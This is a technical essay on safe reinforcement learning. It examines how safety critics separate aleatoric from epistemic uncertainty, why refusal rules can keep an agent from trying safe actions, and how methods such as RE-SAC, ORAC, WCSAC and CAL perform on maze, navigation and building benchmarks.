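Dividing the disagreement by the spread of a single crossing removes this effect, because the result is 1/√n for both passages. That ratio is useful for finding where the agent has little data, but a comparison with a cost limit requires the error in units of cost. The mean cost of Passage A is 1.2 below our limit of 5. For that gap to be at least two standard errors, the standard error must be at most 0.6, which takes 81 crossings. The quieter passage has the same mean and needs only one crossing.

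Training can also prevent the disagreement from reaching zero. Suppose each critic moves its prediction 1% of the way towards every cost it samples, and the critics sample separately. Older crossings gradually lose their influence, so each prediction keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 0.38. An agent should have that much uncertainty after about 200 crossings, but the fluctuation is just as large after a million. Smaller training steps would reduce it but slow the critics' learning.

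### A collapse on a simulated bus line

In *RE-SAC*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) originally blamed this kind of confusion for a collapse in training. Their agent decides how long to hold each bus at a stop to keep the buses evenly spaced. The simulated line has 22 stops and runs for 13 hours a day, with random passenger arrivals and travel speeds. The critics predict reward, and the task has no separate cost.

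RE-SAC trains an ensemble, usually of ten critics, and subtracts two penalties from their training targets. The first is proportional to the variance between the critics and represents epistemic uncertainty. The second is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the networks' weights and is supposed to protect against aleatoric risk. The policy also avoids actions on which the critics disagree, because it maximises the mean of their predictions minus twice the standard deviation.

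In the first version of the paper, RE-SAC reached a total reward of about −400,000, compared with −550,000 for soft actor-critic. Without the weight penalty, RE-SAC's reward collapsed to −1.2 million partway through training. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the ensemble had treated noise as missing data and become more and more pessimistic.

The design does not support this explanation well. The weight penalty is the same for every state and action at any point in training, so it would lower the values of Passages A and B equally. It may keep the networks' predictions smoother, but it cannot measure how random an action's outcome is. The method never estimated aleatoric uncertainty, so removing the penalty does not remove such an estimate.

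A later revision of the paper withdraws the claim to have separated the two kinds of uncertainty. It also adds two training runs for most methods, and these confirm that the variant without the weight penalty is unstable. The table gives the mean reward, in thousands, over the last 100 training episodes.

| Method | Reward, three runs |
|---|---|
| RE-SAC, ten critics | −435 ± 16 |
| RE-SAC, five critics | −569 ± 217 |
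| Soft actor-critic | −504 ± 30 |
| Weight penalty only | −519 ± 19 |
| Disagreement penalty only | −926 ± 170 |

The revision's controlled experiments suggest that the cause was instead the critics' shared training target, which was based on the lowest of their predictions. When Zhang and colleagues used the mean, the return improved and the bias in the predicted values shrank in all three runs. Adding the weight penalty lowered the return in all three.

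Using the lowest prediction in each target can turn small disagreements among critics into a large bias. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. Each target includes this shortfall and passes it back to earlier states. If the critics' predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.1 at every step of a task that never ends, the shortfalls add up to a bias of about 15 at γ = 0.99. A pessimistic safety critic uses the highest prediction instead, so its predicted cost would be about 15 too high.

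Noise may still contribute to the collapse, because it causes some of the disagreement that lowers the minimum. But all of the controlled experiments used the same noisy simulator, so they do not show how much it contributes. Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty may therefore partly explain the collapse, but the evidence that the training target contributed is stronger.

Two other results weaken the evidence from RE-SAC. A simple rule that holds a bus for half the difference between the gaps behind and ahead of it, up to 60 seconds, scored −437,000 in a single run, about the same as RE-SAC with ten critics. The paper also reports an average prediction error of 1,647 for RE-SAC and 4,343 for soft actor-critic. But the RE-SAC figure uses the critic that came closest to the observed return in each state, after rescaling the predictions to match the returns. An agent can't choose its critic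 that way because it doesn't know the return in advance.

### What the agent can observe

Suppose a camera at Passage A shows the agent whether the guard is there, much as the lookout did in the earlier example. The passage has not changed, but the agent now knows what was previously a matter of chance. The title of a 2009 paper by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen contains the question "Aleatory or epistemic?" We can't answer that question for the guard until we specify what the agent observes.

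Memory can have the same effect as a sensor. If the guard came exactly every tenth day, a critic that saw only the passage would learn a 10% risk, while one that also received a count of the days could predict every visit.

The bus line has a similar hidden variable. The agent observes the gaps between buses, the current speed, the stop and the time of day, but not how many passengers are waiting further along the line. Passenger counters at the stops would make part of the aleatoric noise predictable, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as irreducible.

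When an agent lacks a relevant observation, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty rises. The estimate is correct for that agent, since more crossings would not reduce the uncertainty, but a designer could wrongly conclude that nothing else would reduce it either. With the camera, the agent could cross Passage A on nine days out of ten and never meet the guard.

The new sensor initially increases the critics' ignorance, because they have to learn what each picture means. The guard appears on one day in ten, so the agent needs about 90 crossings to collect nine examples with the guard in view. If a hidden condition stays the same throughout training, for instance because the guard is on leave, nothing in the data will raise either reading.

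### A policy that keeps changing

The cost return includes the costs of the agent's later actions, so it can change when the policy does. Suppose a corridor leads to a fork, where one passage always costs 2 and the other always costs 8. If the policy always takes the same passage, the cost of entering the corridor is certain. If training keeps switching the policy between the two, the critic receives targets of both 2 and 8. It may learn to predict each with equal probability, giving a standard deviation of 3, even though each passage has a fixed cost. Its estimate of aleatoric risk is then too high until the policy settles.

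A policy that maximises predicted reward tends to choose actions whose value the critic overestimates. Each update changes which errors the policy exploits, so the critic's targets vary even in a deterministic environment. Özalp (2026) builds a method on this effect in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, calling the variation irreducible and treating it as aleatoric uncertainty. But the variation is reducible, because it would disappear if training stopped changing the policy.

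To counter the overestimation without an ensemble, the method trains one distributional critic and subtracts a multiple of its predicted spread from the training targets. A policy that must keep costs low creates the opposite bias, because it favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Li and colleagues cite this underestimation as a reason methods that learn from stored experience often produce unsafe policies. A changing policy can therefore make a safety critic's predicted spread too wide and its mean too low.

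Özalp's critic also measures only the randomness of the next step, because its targets use the mean prediction for the next state. One step before the entrance to Passage A, a fully trained critic of this kind would predict a cost of about 3.8 with no spread, although the crossing can cost 20. Measuring the next step's randomness is enough to correct a biased target, but not to calculate the CVaR of an action.

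A policy change can also make the epistemic reading too low. When a policy that always turned back before Passage B starts to cross it, the critics' estimates still agree at the start of the corridor leading to it. Their disagreement about B takes several updates to propagate back to that point.

### Critics that share their targets

When critics are trained on a shared mean target, as in *BCPPO*, they agree at the start of the corridor to Passage B. As a result, neither the epistemic nor the aleatoric estimate reflects the epistemic uncertainty at the entrance.

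Mixing the critics' quantiles into one target instead gives the corridor a target of 2 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1. Every critic learns this distribution, so all ten agree, and each has a variance of about 29. Epistemic uncertainty at the entrance now appears as aleatoric uncertainty one step earlier, and the critics learn the same distribution for a corridor to Passage B as for a corridor to Passage A.

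Li and colleagues mix quantiles in this way and also drop the lowest costs from the mixture to make the target more pessimistic. Dropping them raises the predicted cost but does not restore the disagreement. They acknowledge that their control of cost during exploration assumes accurate critics and is ineffective when the critics lack data, especially early in training.

UA-DQN has a related limit. Its two networks learn from the targets of a third, so its estimate of epistemic uncertainty covers only the next step, as the paper acknowledges. The estimate can reveal an action the agent has rarely taken, but not a familiar action that leads to unfamiliar states.

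### Testing a separation

A direct test is to change one kind of uncertainty and measure the effect on the estimates of both. Adding noise should raise only the aleatoric estimate, and removing data should raise only the epistemic one. Even correct estimates do not separate quite this cleanly, as Passage A shows.

| Data on Passage A | Correct aleatoric reading | Correct epistemic reading |
|---|---|---|
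| 900 crossings | 5.4 | 0.18 |
| 900 crossings with twice the spread | 10.8 | 0.36 |
| 9 crossings | 5.4 | 1.8 |

Setting the cost of a quiet crossing to 0.2 and that of a guarded one to 36.2 doubles the spread without changing the mean. The epistemic reading also doubles, because noisier data gives less information about the mean. A tester who expected it to stay the same would reject a correct method. However, the epistemic reading rises by only 0.18, while the aleatoric reading rises by 5.4, so the test should compare the size of each change with what theory predicts.

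Removing data can also lower the aleatoric reading. In 39% of samples of nine crossings, the guard never appears, and a critic trained on such a sample would predict no randomness. A fair test therefore has to average over many samples, in an environment where the tester knows the true distribution.

The experiments in *BCPPO* with omitted data and noisy targets are half of such a test on safety critics, because those critics predict only the mean cost and give no estimate of aleatoric uncertainty to check.

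Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, set out four requirements:

- Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in the same environment.
- During training, an agent that explores according to epistemic uncertainty should learn faster than one that explores according to aleatoric uncertainty.
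- After training, epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the one the agent trained in.
- An agent that acts on epistemic uncertainty should also cope better with changed environments than one that acts on aleatoric uncertainty.

To act on one kind of uncertainty, the agent draws a random value for each action from the corresponding distribution and takes the action with the highest draw.

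Charpentier and colleagues tested dropout, ensembles, an evidential network and deep kernel learning, which measures how far a state lies from the training data. They added each to DQN, a standard method that learns the values of a small set of actions, and trained it five times on three simple control tasks. The critics estimated reward, with no cost limit.

Only the evidential network's epistemic uncertainty fell during training. For the other methods, it rose or did not settle. Part of the rise may be harmless, because returns grow as an agent improves, and errors in the same units can grow with them. The evidential network and deep kernel learning reliably detected an environment in which every observation was random noise, while dropout and ensembles did poorly. Pure noise is much easier for a safety critic to detect than a dangerous passage with a familiar-looking entrance.

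The second and fourth requirements fared better. Every method that estimated both kinds of uncertainty learned faster when it used the epistemic kind to guide exploration. On two of the tasks, CartPole and LunarLander, it also had fewer failures, which Charpentier and colleagues measure by counting finished episodes.

None of the four requirements tests whether the aleatoric estimate is correct. A method that reported arbitrary noise as aleatoric uncertainty would pass the comparison, because acting on that noise would still slow learning. The requirements also don't include a rise in the aleatoric estimate when the environment becomes more random. They therefore test whether an epistemic estimate is useful more than whether a method has separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

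### Why the formulas can mislead

Even an exact calculation can classify most of an agent's uncertainty as aleatoric when the agent has no experience of the action. Suppose an agent has never crossed a passage and knows only that each crossing has a cost of 2 or 20. It considers every frequency of the higher cost between 0 and 100% equally likely. The entropy of the next cost is then 1 bit. The average entropy across the possible frequencies, which measures aleatoric uncertainty, is 0.72 bits. The remaining 0.28 bits are the mutual information between the next cost and the frequency, which measures epistemic uncertainty.

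Now suppose a second agent additionally knows that the cost never varies, but gives even odds to 2 and 20. Its mutual information is 1 bit, so the formula assigns it more than three times as much ignorance as the first agent, even though it knows more about the passage. This happens because mutual information measures how much the next crossing would reveal. One crossing is enough to learn a constant cost, but it provides little information about an unknown frequency.

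The law of total variance similarly splits the first agent's pooled variance of 81 into 54 from chance and 27 from ignorance. But the agent has no data on the passage, and the true variance due to chance could be anything from 0 to 81. The 54 is an average over the agent's guesses about that variance. A designer who read it as a measurement would conclude that more data could remove only a third of the uncertainty, but if the cost turns out to be constant, more data would remove all of it.

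Evidential critics have a different problem, which follows from the four numbers they predict. In the usual training loss, the fit to the data depends on the evidence n and the scale θ only through the product

θ(1 + 1/n).

Many pairs of n and θ give the same product and fit the data equally well. If the total variance is 29.16 and the shape κ is 2, for example, a critic can report:

| Evidence n | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
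|---|---|---|
| 9 | 26.24 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 14.58 | 14.58 |
| 1/9 | 2.92 | 26.24 |

Observed costs can't be used to tell which row is right, so the choice depends on the penalty for confident errors, |z − m|(2n + κ). On Passage A, even a perfect prediction of the mean differs from the cost of a single crossing by 3.24 on average, so the penalty never disappears. A critic that could choose its four numbers freely would keep lowering n and θ together, because this reduces the penalty without worsening the fit. It would end up classifying all of the randomness in Passage A as ignorance.

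A neural network can't choose the numbers freely for each action, and a small weight on the penalty slows the drift. Shithil and Liu's estimate responded to the amount of data, so the penalty cannot have been the only influence on it. Still, noise pushes this type of critic towards a higher epistemic estimate, and a gate based on that estimate would intervene more often in noisy places, even familiar ones.

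The evidential network that Charpentier and colleagues used avoids the problem by basing n on the training data. A separate part of the network estimates how densely that data covers states similar to the current one, and n is proportional to this density. This may explain why the network's epistemic uncertainty fell with training, but it also makes the epistemic estimate depend on which states the network represents as similar. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) also estimates both kinds of uncertainty with an evidential approach, which is intended to keep them separate without UA-DQN's extra networks.

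### Benchmarks in classification

The broadest tests of separation come from image classification. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared a wide range of methods, including Bayesian and evidential ones, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found that no existing approach produced aleatoric and epistemic estimates that were distinct in practice. For most pairs of estimates, the rank correlation was at least 0.78, so an image that scored high on one usually scored high on the other.

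*Measuring Uncertainty Disentanglement Error in Classification* (2024) notes that estimates of either kind of uncertainty are hard to judge because most datasets do not provide the true amounts. It compares ways of splitting uncertainty across several models and datasets. The split based on entropy and mutual information did better than one in which the network predicts a mean and a variance for each class score. This result does not contradict Mucsányi and colleagues, since the better split may still mix the two kinds.

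A classifier has an easier task than a safety critic in one respect, because its labels are fixed, while a critic's targets change with the policy and include the critic's own predictions. The failures on ImageNet must therefore have other causes, which can also affect a safety critic. The correlation of 0.78 does not carry over, because choosing among labels is a different problem from predicting an accumulated cost.

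In safe reinforcement learning, a correlation between estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is doubtful evidence that a critic has failed to separate them. An agent that learns to avoid regions with unpredictable costs collects little data there, so both uncertainties are high in the same places. Even perfectly accurate estimates would then be correlated.

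## Safe actions that are never tried

An agent can keep overestimating the cost of a safe action, because it refuses the action and so gets no data to correct the estimate. It soon corrects an underestimate, because it takes the action and observes the real cost.

### How a refusal sustains itself

Take a rule that refuses an action when its upper cost bound exceeds the limit:

refuse if m + βσ > d,

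where m is the mean of the critics' predictions and σ is their disagreement. Suppose Passage B is in truth harmless and costs 2 every day. Before the first crossing, m is 3.8 and σ is 5.4, so with β = 1 the upper bound is 9.2. The limit is 5, so the agent refuses B. The next morning the critics have no new data on B, the bound is still 9.2, and the agent refuses again. Any β above 0.22 has the same result.

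If each training update on B moved every critic's estimate 1% of the way towards the observed cost of 2, the upper bound would fall below 5 after only 88 updates. But the rule prevents the crossing that would provide data for the first update.

How hard the loop is to escape depends on how the agent uses its critic. An action filter blocks every attempt to cross B, including random ones, so only training on other passages can change the prediction for B. A Lagrange multiplier makes escape easier, because the policy still acts partly at random and may cross B by accident. If the agent avoids every passage, the multiplier should also fall until cost has little weight.

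### Averse to chance, optimistic about ignorance

The proposed remedy is to stay averse to bad luck but assume the best about costs that the critics have not learned. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) made an early case for this in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*. Their Bellman update shifts probability from the low end of the predicted return distribution to the high end, which makes the agent explore more. This optimism is meant to help the agent quickly find a policy with a good CVaR. They prove that, when evaluating a policy in a problem small enough to represent with a table of states, the update converges and stays optimistic.

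Optimism makes sense only if the agent can try uncertain actions and learn from the results. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) uses one estimate of epistemic uncertainty with opposite signs, so the agent seeks uncertainty when it explores and avoids it when it must learn from a fixed dataset.

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, combined the two attitudes in a robot planner called RAZER. RAZER has no safety critic. An ensemble of networks predicts the next state, each network giving a mean and a variance, and the planner uses these predictions to compare sequences of actions. In the main exploration test it samples 128 sequences of 30 actions, refits its sampling to the ten best, repeats this three times, takes one action and plans again. Lower scores are better:

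score = expected task cost + w₁ × predicted randomness − w₂ × disagreement + safety penalty

With both weights at 1, the first three terms give passage A a score of 3.8 + 5.4 = 9.2 and passage B a score of 3.8 − 5.4 = −1.6, so the planner would try B and avoid A.

The safety penalty, by contrast, counts both kinds of uncertainty. It applies when the predicted probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a tolerance. Vlastelica and colleagues write that separating the two kinds is neither required nor desirable for this penalty. If a cost of 20 counts as forbidden, A and B each have a 10% probability of incurring it, so a tolerance of 5% penalises them equally. B then stays blocked even if it is harmless, because RAZER is optimistic only about actions that already look safe enough.

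The BridgeMaze exploration test has three bridges over lava. The longest has walls, a shorter one has none, and the shortest is open to random gusts of wind. PETS, a planner that only averages over the ensemble, found the unwalled bridge and explored little else. RAZER adds a bonus for disagreement within the ensemble, and it covered more of the maze as the weight on that bonus increased. Excluding the wind from the bonus was important because an agent that sought randomness could have stayed at the windy bridge indefinitely.

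Both planners then used the same model, trained on widely explored data. PETS reached the goal in 58% of 50 runs and RAZER in up to 96%, depending on the penalty for randomness. When that penalty was too large, the agent moved slowly and earned less. PETS failed because it now sometimes tried the windy bridge, which it had avoided earlier for lack of data. So exploration can make an agent that ignores randomness more dangerous.

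BridgeMaze supports the claim that exploration needs the epistemic part alone, but Vlastelica and colleagues measured how much of the maze the agent covered, not how often it fell into the lava. Two of their other tests, with a robot arm and a four-legged robot, used the true simulator instead of a learned model, so there was nothing left to learn. These tests therefore concern only chance and the safety penalty.

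### How ORAC explores

McCarthy and colleagues applied the same idea to safety critics in Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), an extension of WCSAC. ORAC trains an ensemble of quantile cost critics and keeps two policies. The exploration policy only chooses actions during training. The target policy learns exactly as in WCSAC and is the one used after training.

To find an optimistic cost for an action, ORAC first compares the critics at each quantile. If μ_k is their average for quantile k and σ_k is their disagreement there, the lower bound is

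q_k = μ_k − βσ_k.

The method then averages these bounds over the worst share α of outcomes. For the worst 5% of Passage A, every critic predicts 20, so the disagreement is zero and the estimate is 20 for any β. For Passage B, the critics' average prediction is 3.8 at every quantile and their disagreement is 5.4, so with β = 1 the estimate is −1.6. A negative cost is impossible, but ORAC still favours trying B over A, as intended.

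The estimate also changes the weight that exploration gives to cost. If λ is the learned multiplier and L is the optimistic estimate, the weight becomes

λ − (d − L), or zero if that is negative.

With our limit of 5, the weight is λ + 15 for A and λ − 6.6 for B. The cost of B therefore has no effect on exploration unless λ is above 6.6.

ORAC estimates reward optimistically by adding a multiple of the disagreement between two reward critics to their mean. It then subtracts the weighted cost estimate and finds the direction in which a small change to the target policy's action would most increase the result. The exploration policy shifts its average action in that direction. For a one-dimensional action, the printed formula gives a shift of δ standard deviations of the policy, where δ starts at 4 and falls steadily to zero during training.

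The action shifts by the same distance whether the new action looks slightly better or much better. The direction of the shift comes from the slope at the current action, which cannot be used to detect a good action beyond a bad one.

ORAC also needs its critics to disagree. If all ten critics wrongly predicted 20 for Passage B, the lower bound would be 20 for every β and B would stay blocked. Li and colleagues built a later method on the same per-quantile bounds. They name the reliability of this disagreement as its main limitation, because its critics share mixed targets.

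### The guarded maze

The GuardedMaze experiment tests whether risk aversion can stop an agent from finding a safe route. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, designed the original maze, in which a guard on the short path takes away reward. McCarthy and colleagues gave it a separate cost. The agent starts at a random point in the lower left quarter and can reach the goal in two ways:

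- The short path costs 2, or 20 if the guard is there, exactly as Passage A does.
- The long path always costs 4 but takes more steps.

The agent loses one point of reward per step, up to 32 points, and earns 16 for reaching the goal. The cost limit is 5, and the risk-averse methods apply it to the worst 5% of episodes. The guard appears in 15% of episodes in one setting, where the short path has a mean cost of 4.7, and in 10% in the other. In both settings, the short path meets the limit on average but exceeds it in the worst 5% of crossings, so only the long path is acceptable.

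Each method had ten training runs of 500,000 steps per setting. The table shows how many runs ended with the long path.

| Method | Guard in 15% of episodes | Guard in 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| WCSAC | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| ORAC | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

SAC-Lagrangian limits only the mean, so it took the short path every time. When WCSAC failed, it took neither path and never reached the goal.

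ORAC's advantage in this maze is probably real, although with ten runs each, the difference in either setting alone could be luck. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would divide the successes at least this unevenly, gives a two-sided p of about 0.09 for the first setting and 0.07 for the second. Both settings favour ORAC, and an exact test that combines them gives a p of about 0.004 if all the runs are independent.

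The evidence that ORAC also learns faster is much weaker. McCarthy and colleagues report an average of 230,000 steps for ORAC and 308,000 for WCSAC in the first setting, but they count every failed run as 500,000 steps. Without its four failed runs, WCSAC averages 180,000 steps over the remaining six, which is faster than ORAC. In the second setting, excluding failed runs gives averages of about 204,000 for ORAC and 250,000 for WCSAC, though WCSAC's average comes from three runs.

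### Navigation and a building

McCarthy and colleagues also trained both methods on two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Each method used five cost critics and a cost limit of 10, applied to the worst half or the worst quarter of episodes. The cost columns show the average cost over the same share of episodes.

| Task and share limited | Return, WCSAC | Return, ORAC | Cost, WCSAC | Cost, ORAC |
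|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, worst half | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, worst quarter | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, worst half | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, worst quarter | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

The differences are small and do not all favour ORAC. In the last row, the paper calls ORAC's return significantly higher, but the gap of 1.1 is well within the reported spreads of 3.1 and 3.7. The clearest gain is the lower cost on PointButton1 with the limit on the worst half, and it depends on the settings. The cost exceeded the limit with β at 0.5 (14.3) or 1.5 (10.3) instead of 1, and with three or eight critics instead of five. With two critics, it stayed just within the limit.

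Li and colleagues found much the same when they tested exploration strategies on harder navigation tasks. Their quantile critics did about as well without optimistic exploration as with ORAC's version or their own. They reimplemented ORAC because its code was not available, so the comparison tests the idea more than the original program.

The result from CityLearn, a simulation of a building's energy use, is more favourable. The agent earns reward by drawing less power from the grid and incurs cost when rooms get too warm or too cold. It cannot influence the random power cuts, but it can prepare for them by charging a battery. With a cost limit of 720 on the worst 5% of months, ORAC's return was −1,299 and WCSAC's was −1,418, a gap of nearly three standard errors if the reported spreads are standard deviations over the ten runs. Their costs were almost equal, at 703 and 700. SAC-Lagrangian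 had a far better return, −606, but even its average cost exceeded the limit. Much of the reward lost to caution in this task therefore remains lost under ORAC.

### Why did WCSAC stand still?

McCarthy and colleagues reason that WCSAC got stuck in the maze because its critics overestimated the cost of the long path, which would be an example of the blocking loop. But they report neither the predicted cost of that path nor how often the failed agents had taken it. ORAC's success does not confirm this explanation either, because ORAC is optimistic about both reward and cost. No maze experiment tests either kind of optimism alone, so the improvement could come entirely from optimism about reward.

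In early experiments, agents got stuck in the upper right corner of the maze and did not explore the long path enough, so the authors added a bonus of one point of reward in that corner. The bonus does not change the predicted cost of the path, so the agents seem to have got stuck at least partly because they predicted too little reward for continuing. Both methods received the bonus, which keeps the comparison fair, but ORAC had this help when it succeeded ten times out of ten.

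The effect of the guard's frequency is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. The guard never stands on the long path. If critics overestimated the long path's cost because they had seen the guard's cost elsewhere, WCSAC should have failed more often when the guard was frequent, but it failed more often when the guard was rare. When the guard is rare, the critic takes longer to learn that the short path breaks the limit, and by then the policy may vary its actions too little to find another route. This second explanation fits the results better, but nobody has tested it.

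An agent that stands still incurs no cost, so the multiplier λ should fall until the agent moves again in pursuit of reward. If the agent still doesn't move, either the safety critics predict high costs even for standing still, or the reward critics predict no gain from moving. A record of λ during the failed runs would help distinguish these explanations.

Optimisation may also be part of the problem. McCarthy and colleagues calculated CVaR differently for the navigation and building tasks, which makes the limit easier to optimise there. In the maze, WCSAC with that calculation did not find the solution under any conditions, which they attribute to added difficulties in optimisation. The maze and its costs were the same, so an agent can fail there for reasons that have little to do with ignorance.

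Greenberg and colleagues measured what the stuck agent had experienced in the original maze. Their risk-averse learner ran 400 episodes per batch and learned only from the 5% with the lowest returns. It also ended up standing still, even though about 10% of its early episodes reached the goal by the long path, and this share rose to as much as 50% around the 15th batch. None of these episodes was among the worst 5%, so the training discarded all of them. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

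A learner in this state is very unlikely to escape it. After about ten batches, the worst 5% of episodes in most batches all had a return of −32, the result of standing still. Since the learner improves by comparing returns within that group, those batches gave it nothing to learn from. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a quarter of all episodes share the lowest return, the chance of escaping within a million batches of this size is less than one in ten million. A distributional learner trained with CVaR also got stuck at −32.

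The remedy is to start with a learner that is indifferent to risk and make it cautious gradually, while over-sampling training episodes in which the guard imposes a large penalty. It does not use disagreement. Trained this way, the learner learned the long path, with an average return of −7 over the worst 5% of episodes, compared with −63 for a risk-neutral learner. The method requires some control over the training conditions, which a simulator offers but a real street usually does not.

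Blindness to success cannot explain WCSAC's failure in exactly the same way, because WCSAC applies CVaR only to cost and learns about reward from all stored steps. But blindness to success does show that an agent can stand still in this maze even after plenty of experience with the safe route, whereas the blocking loop requires that the agent lack this experience.

Critics can also underestimate cost. When Li and colleagues compared predicted with recorded costs on their navigation tasks, they found underestimates early in training, when an agent would first learn to avoid something. Costs are sparse in those tasks, so the finding may not carry over to the maze. Putting a few hundred crossings of the long path into WCSAC's replay buffer at the start would directly test whether missing data caused the failures. If it did, most of them should disappear.

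### The price of trying

The argument for optimism applies beyond the maze because the refusal rule itself causes the loop. Any agent that never tries unfamiliar actions will give up some harmless ones. The objection is that an optimistic agent must also try harmful actions, and the harm is real even during training.

Suppose that the true cost of Passage B is 20 every day. ORAC's estimate starts at −1.6, so the agent crosses. If each update again moves every critic 1% of the way towards the observed cost, the estimate needs 37 updates to rise above 5. With one update per crossing, the agent incurs the cost of 20 on 37 days before it stops crossing. With ten updates per crossing, it incurs that cost on four days. With β = 2, the value used in the maze, the estimate needs 59 updates.

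*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that underestimating cost does more damage than the overestimated values familiar from ordinary reinforcement learning, because it leads directly to unsafe actions. The Bellman update then passes the error on to earlier states and produces increasingly unsafe policies. ORAC avoids passing the error on because it uses its optimistic estimates only to select actions, not to compute training targets, but the actions it selects can still be unsafe.

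The same work suggests a narrower kind of pessimism. Li and colleagues describe a method that stores the unsafe states the agent has visited and raises the predicted cost around them. The critic would then treat an untried passage as suspect only if it resembled one of those states. B would stay open if its entrance looked ordinary, whether B was harmless or harmful.

Optimism can also cancel the aversion to chance that it is supposed to preserve. In Passage C, where only half of the critics predict the guard, their average for the worst 5% of outcomes is 11.9 and their disagreement is 8.1, so ORAC's estimate with β = 1 is 3.8. The agent would try a passage that is as bad as Passage A according to half of its critics. Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2024) argue more generally, in *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration*, that estimating the two uncertainties separately and adding them up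 leads to excessive risk-taking and unstable behaviour.

McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and is meant only to produce a safe policy at deployment. For future work, they propose an agent that switches between optimism and caution depending on whether it is meeting its limit. In simulated driving, Li and colleagues recorded more unsafe events during training with ORAC's exploration than with their own, and more timeouts after training.

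## Dangerous actions that are allowed

ORAC tries uncertain actions on purpose, but a safety critic can also allow a dangerous action by mistake. The hazard may be missing from the critic's data, or the policy may have found an action whose cost the critic underestimates.

### A hazard missing from the data

Suppose Passage D has a cost of 2 on 99 days in 100 and 500 on the remaining day, independently of the day before. Its mean cost is about 7, which is above our limit of 5. An agent that crosses D 100 times has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of never seeing the cost of 500. If it never does, all ten critics predict a cost of 2 every day. Resampling can't make them disagree, because every crossing in the data has a cost of 2. The aleatoric and epistemic readings are both zero, and the upper cost bound is 2 for any β. If the designers then deploy the agent for 1,000 days, they should expect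 a cost of 500 on ten of them.

A hundred quiet crossings are much weaker evidence of safety than the critics' agreement suggests. By the usual 95% standard, they are consistent with a hazard on up to 3% of days, which would put the mean cost at about 17. It takes 299 quiet crossings to rule out a frequency of 1% by the same standard. The critics' disagreement doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because each network only fits the costs the agent has received.

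More data does not always help either. In simulated driving, Li and colleagues use critics that each predict 25 quantiles, at evenly spaced levels from 0.02 to 0.98. The hazard in Passage D affects only the quantiles above 0.99. Even after a million crossings, a perfectly trained critic of this type would predict 2 at every level and estimate the mean cost as 2 instead of 7. WCSAC's quantile network can represent the hazard because it accepts any fraction between 0 and 1.

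### Errors that the policy seeks out

While the Lagrange multiplier is positive, the policy favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, even where the agent has data. Suppose ten passages each have a true cost of 6, and the critic's errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the lowest of the ten predictions is about 4.5. There is an 82% chance that the critic predicts a cost within the limit of 5 for at least one passage, although all ten exceed it.

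An agent that crosses such a passage observes the cost of 6 and corrects the prediction, but its policy then chooses the next passage whose predicted cost is too low. With ten passages the search ends quickly, because on average fewer than two predictions fall below 5. A robot, however, has a continuous range of actions in many states, and updating the prediction for one action also shifts the predictions for others, so new underestimates keep appearing.

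*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang et al., 2024) explains why these errors matter more for cost than for reward. A reward critic with large errors can still improve the policy if it ranks the actions correctly. The multiplier, however, depends on how the predicted cost compares with a fixed limit. If the predicted cost is 4.5, the real cost is 6 and the limit lies between them, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

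In one comparison, SAC-Lagrangian's cost critic severely underestimated the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* also reports underestimation for CPO and for a Lagrangian method whose multiplier also responds to the trend in cost. Neither comparison shows how much of the error comes from training the policy to choose actions with low predicted cost. A critic whose outputs start near zero will also underestimate cost until the agent has encountered enough harm, especially where harm is rare.

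### Two ways to raise the prediction

CAL, Wu and colleagues' method, uses an upper cost bound, m + βσ, instead of the mean prediction for both the policy and the multiplier. Its critics differ only in their starting weights. With β = 0.5, this bound still rules out Passage B, but it allows Passage D after 100 quiet crossings.

An upper bound leaves fewer policies for the agent to choose from. CAL therefore adds a term that changes the weight on cost immediately, without waiting for the multiplier to adjust. The weight becomes

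λ + ω(m + βσ − d), or zero if that is negative,

where ω is a constant. Suppose λ is 3, ω is 10 and the limit is 5. An upper bound of 5.2 raises the weight to 5, and an upper bound of 4.8 lowers it to 1. At 4.6 the weight is zero, and the policy pursues reward alone. This keeps the policy near the limit, where it would otherwise swing back and forth across it. The agent then collects more data on similar behaviour, the critics' disagreement shrinks, and the upper bound moves closer to the true cost.

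When Wu and colleagues set β to zero, violations rose significantly, and on two navigation tasks the final policy still exceeded the limit. Setting ω to zero caused large swings in both reward and cost. A large β reduced cost but also limited reward. In PointButton2, one of the navigation tasks, the upper bound did not exceed the true cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to costs being sparse in that task. If an ensemble is trained on few harmful outcomes, its members can all predict too low a cost, and adding a multiple of their disagreement then raises the estimate only slightly.

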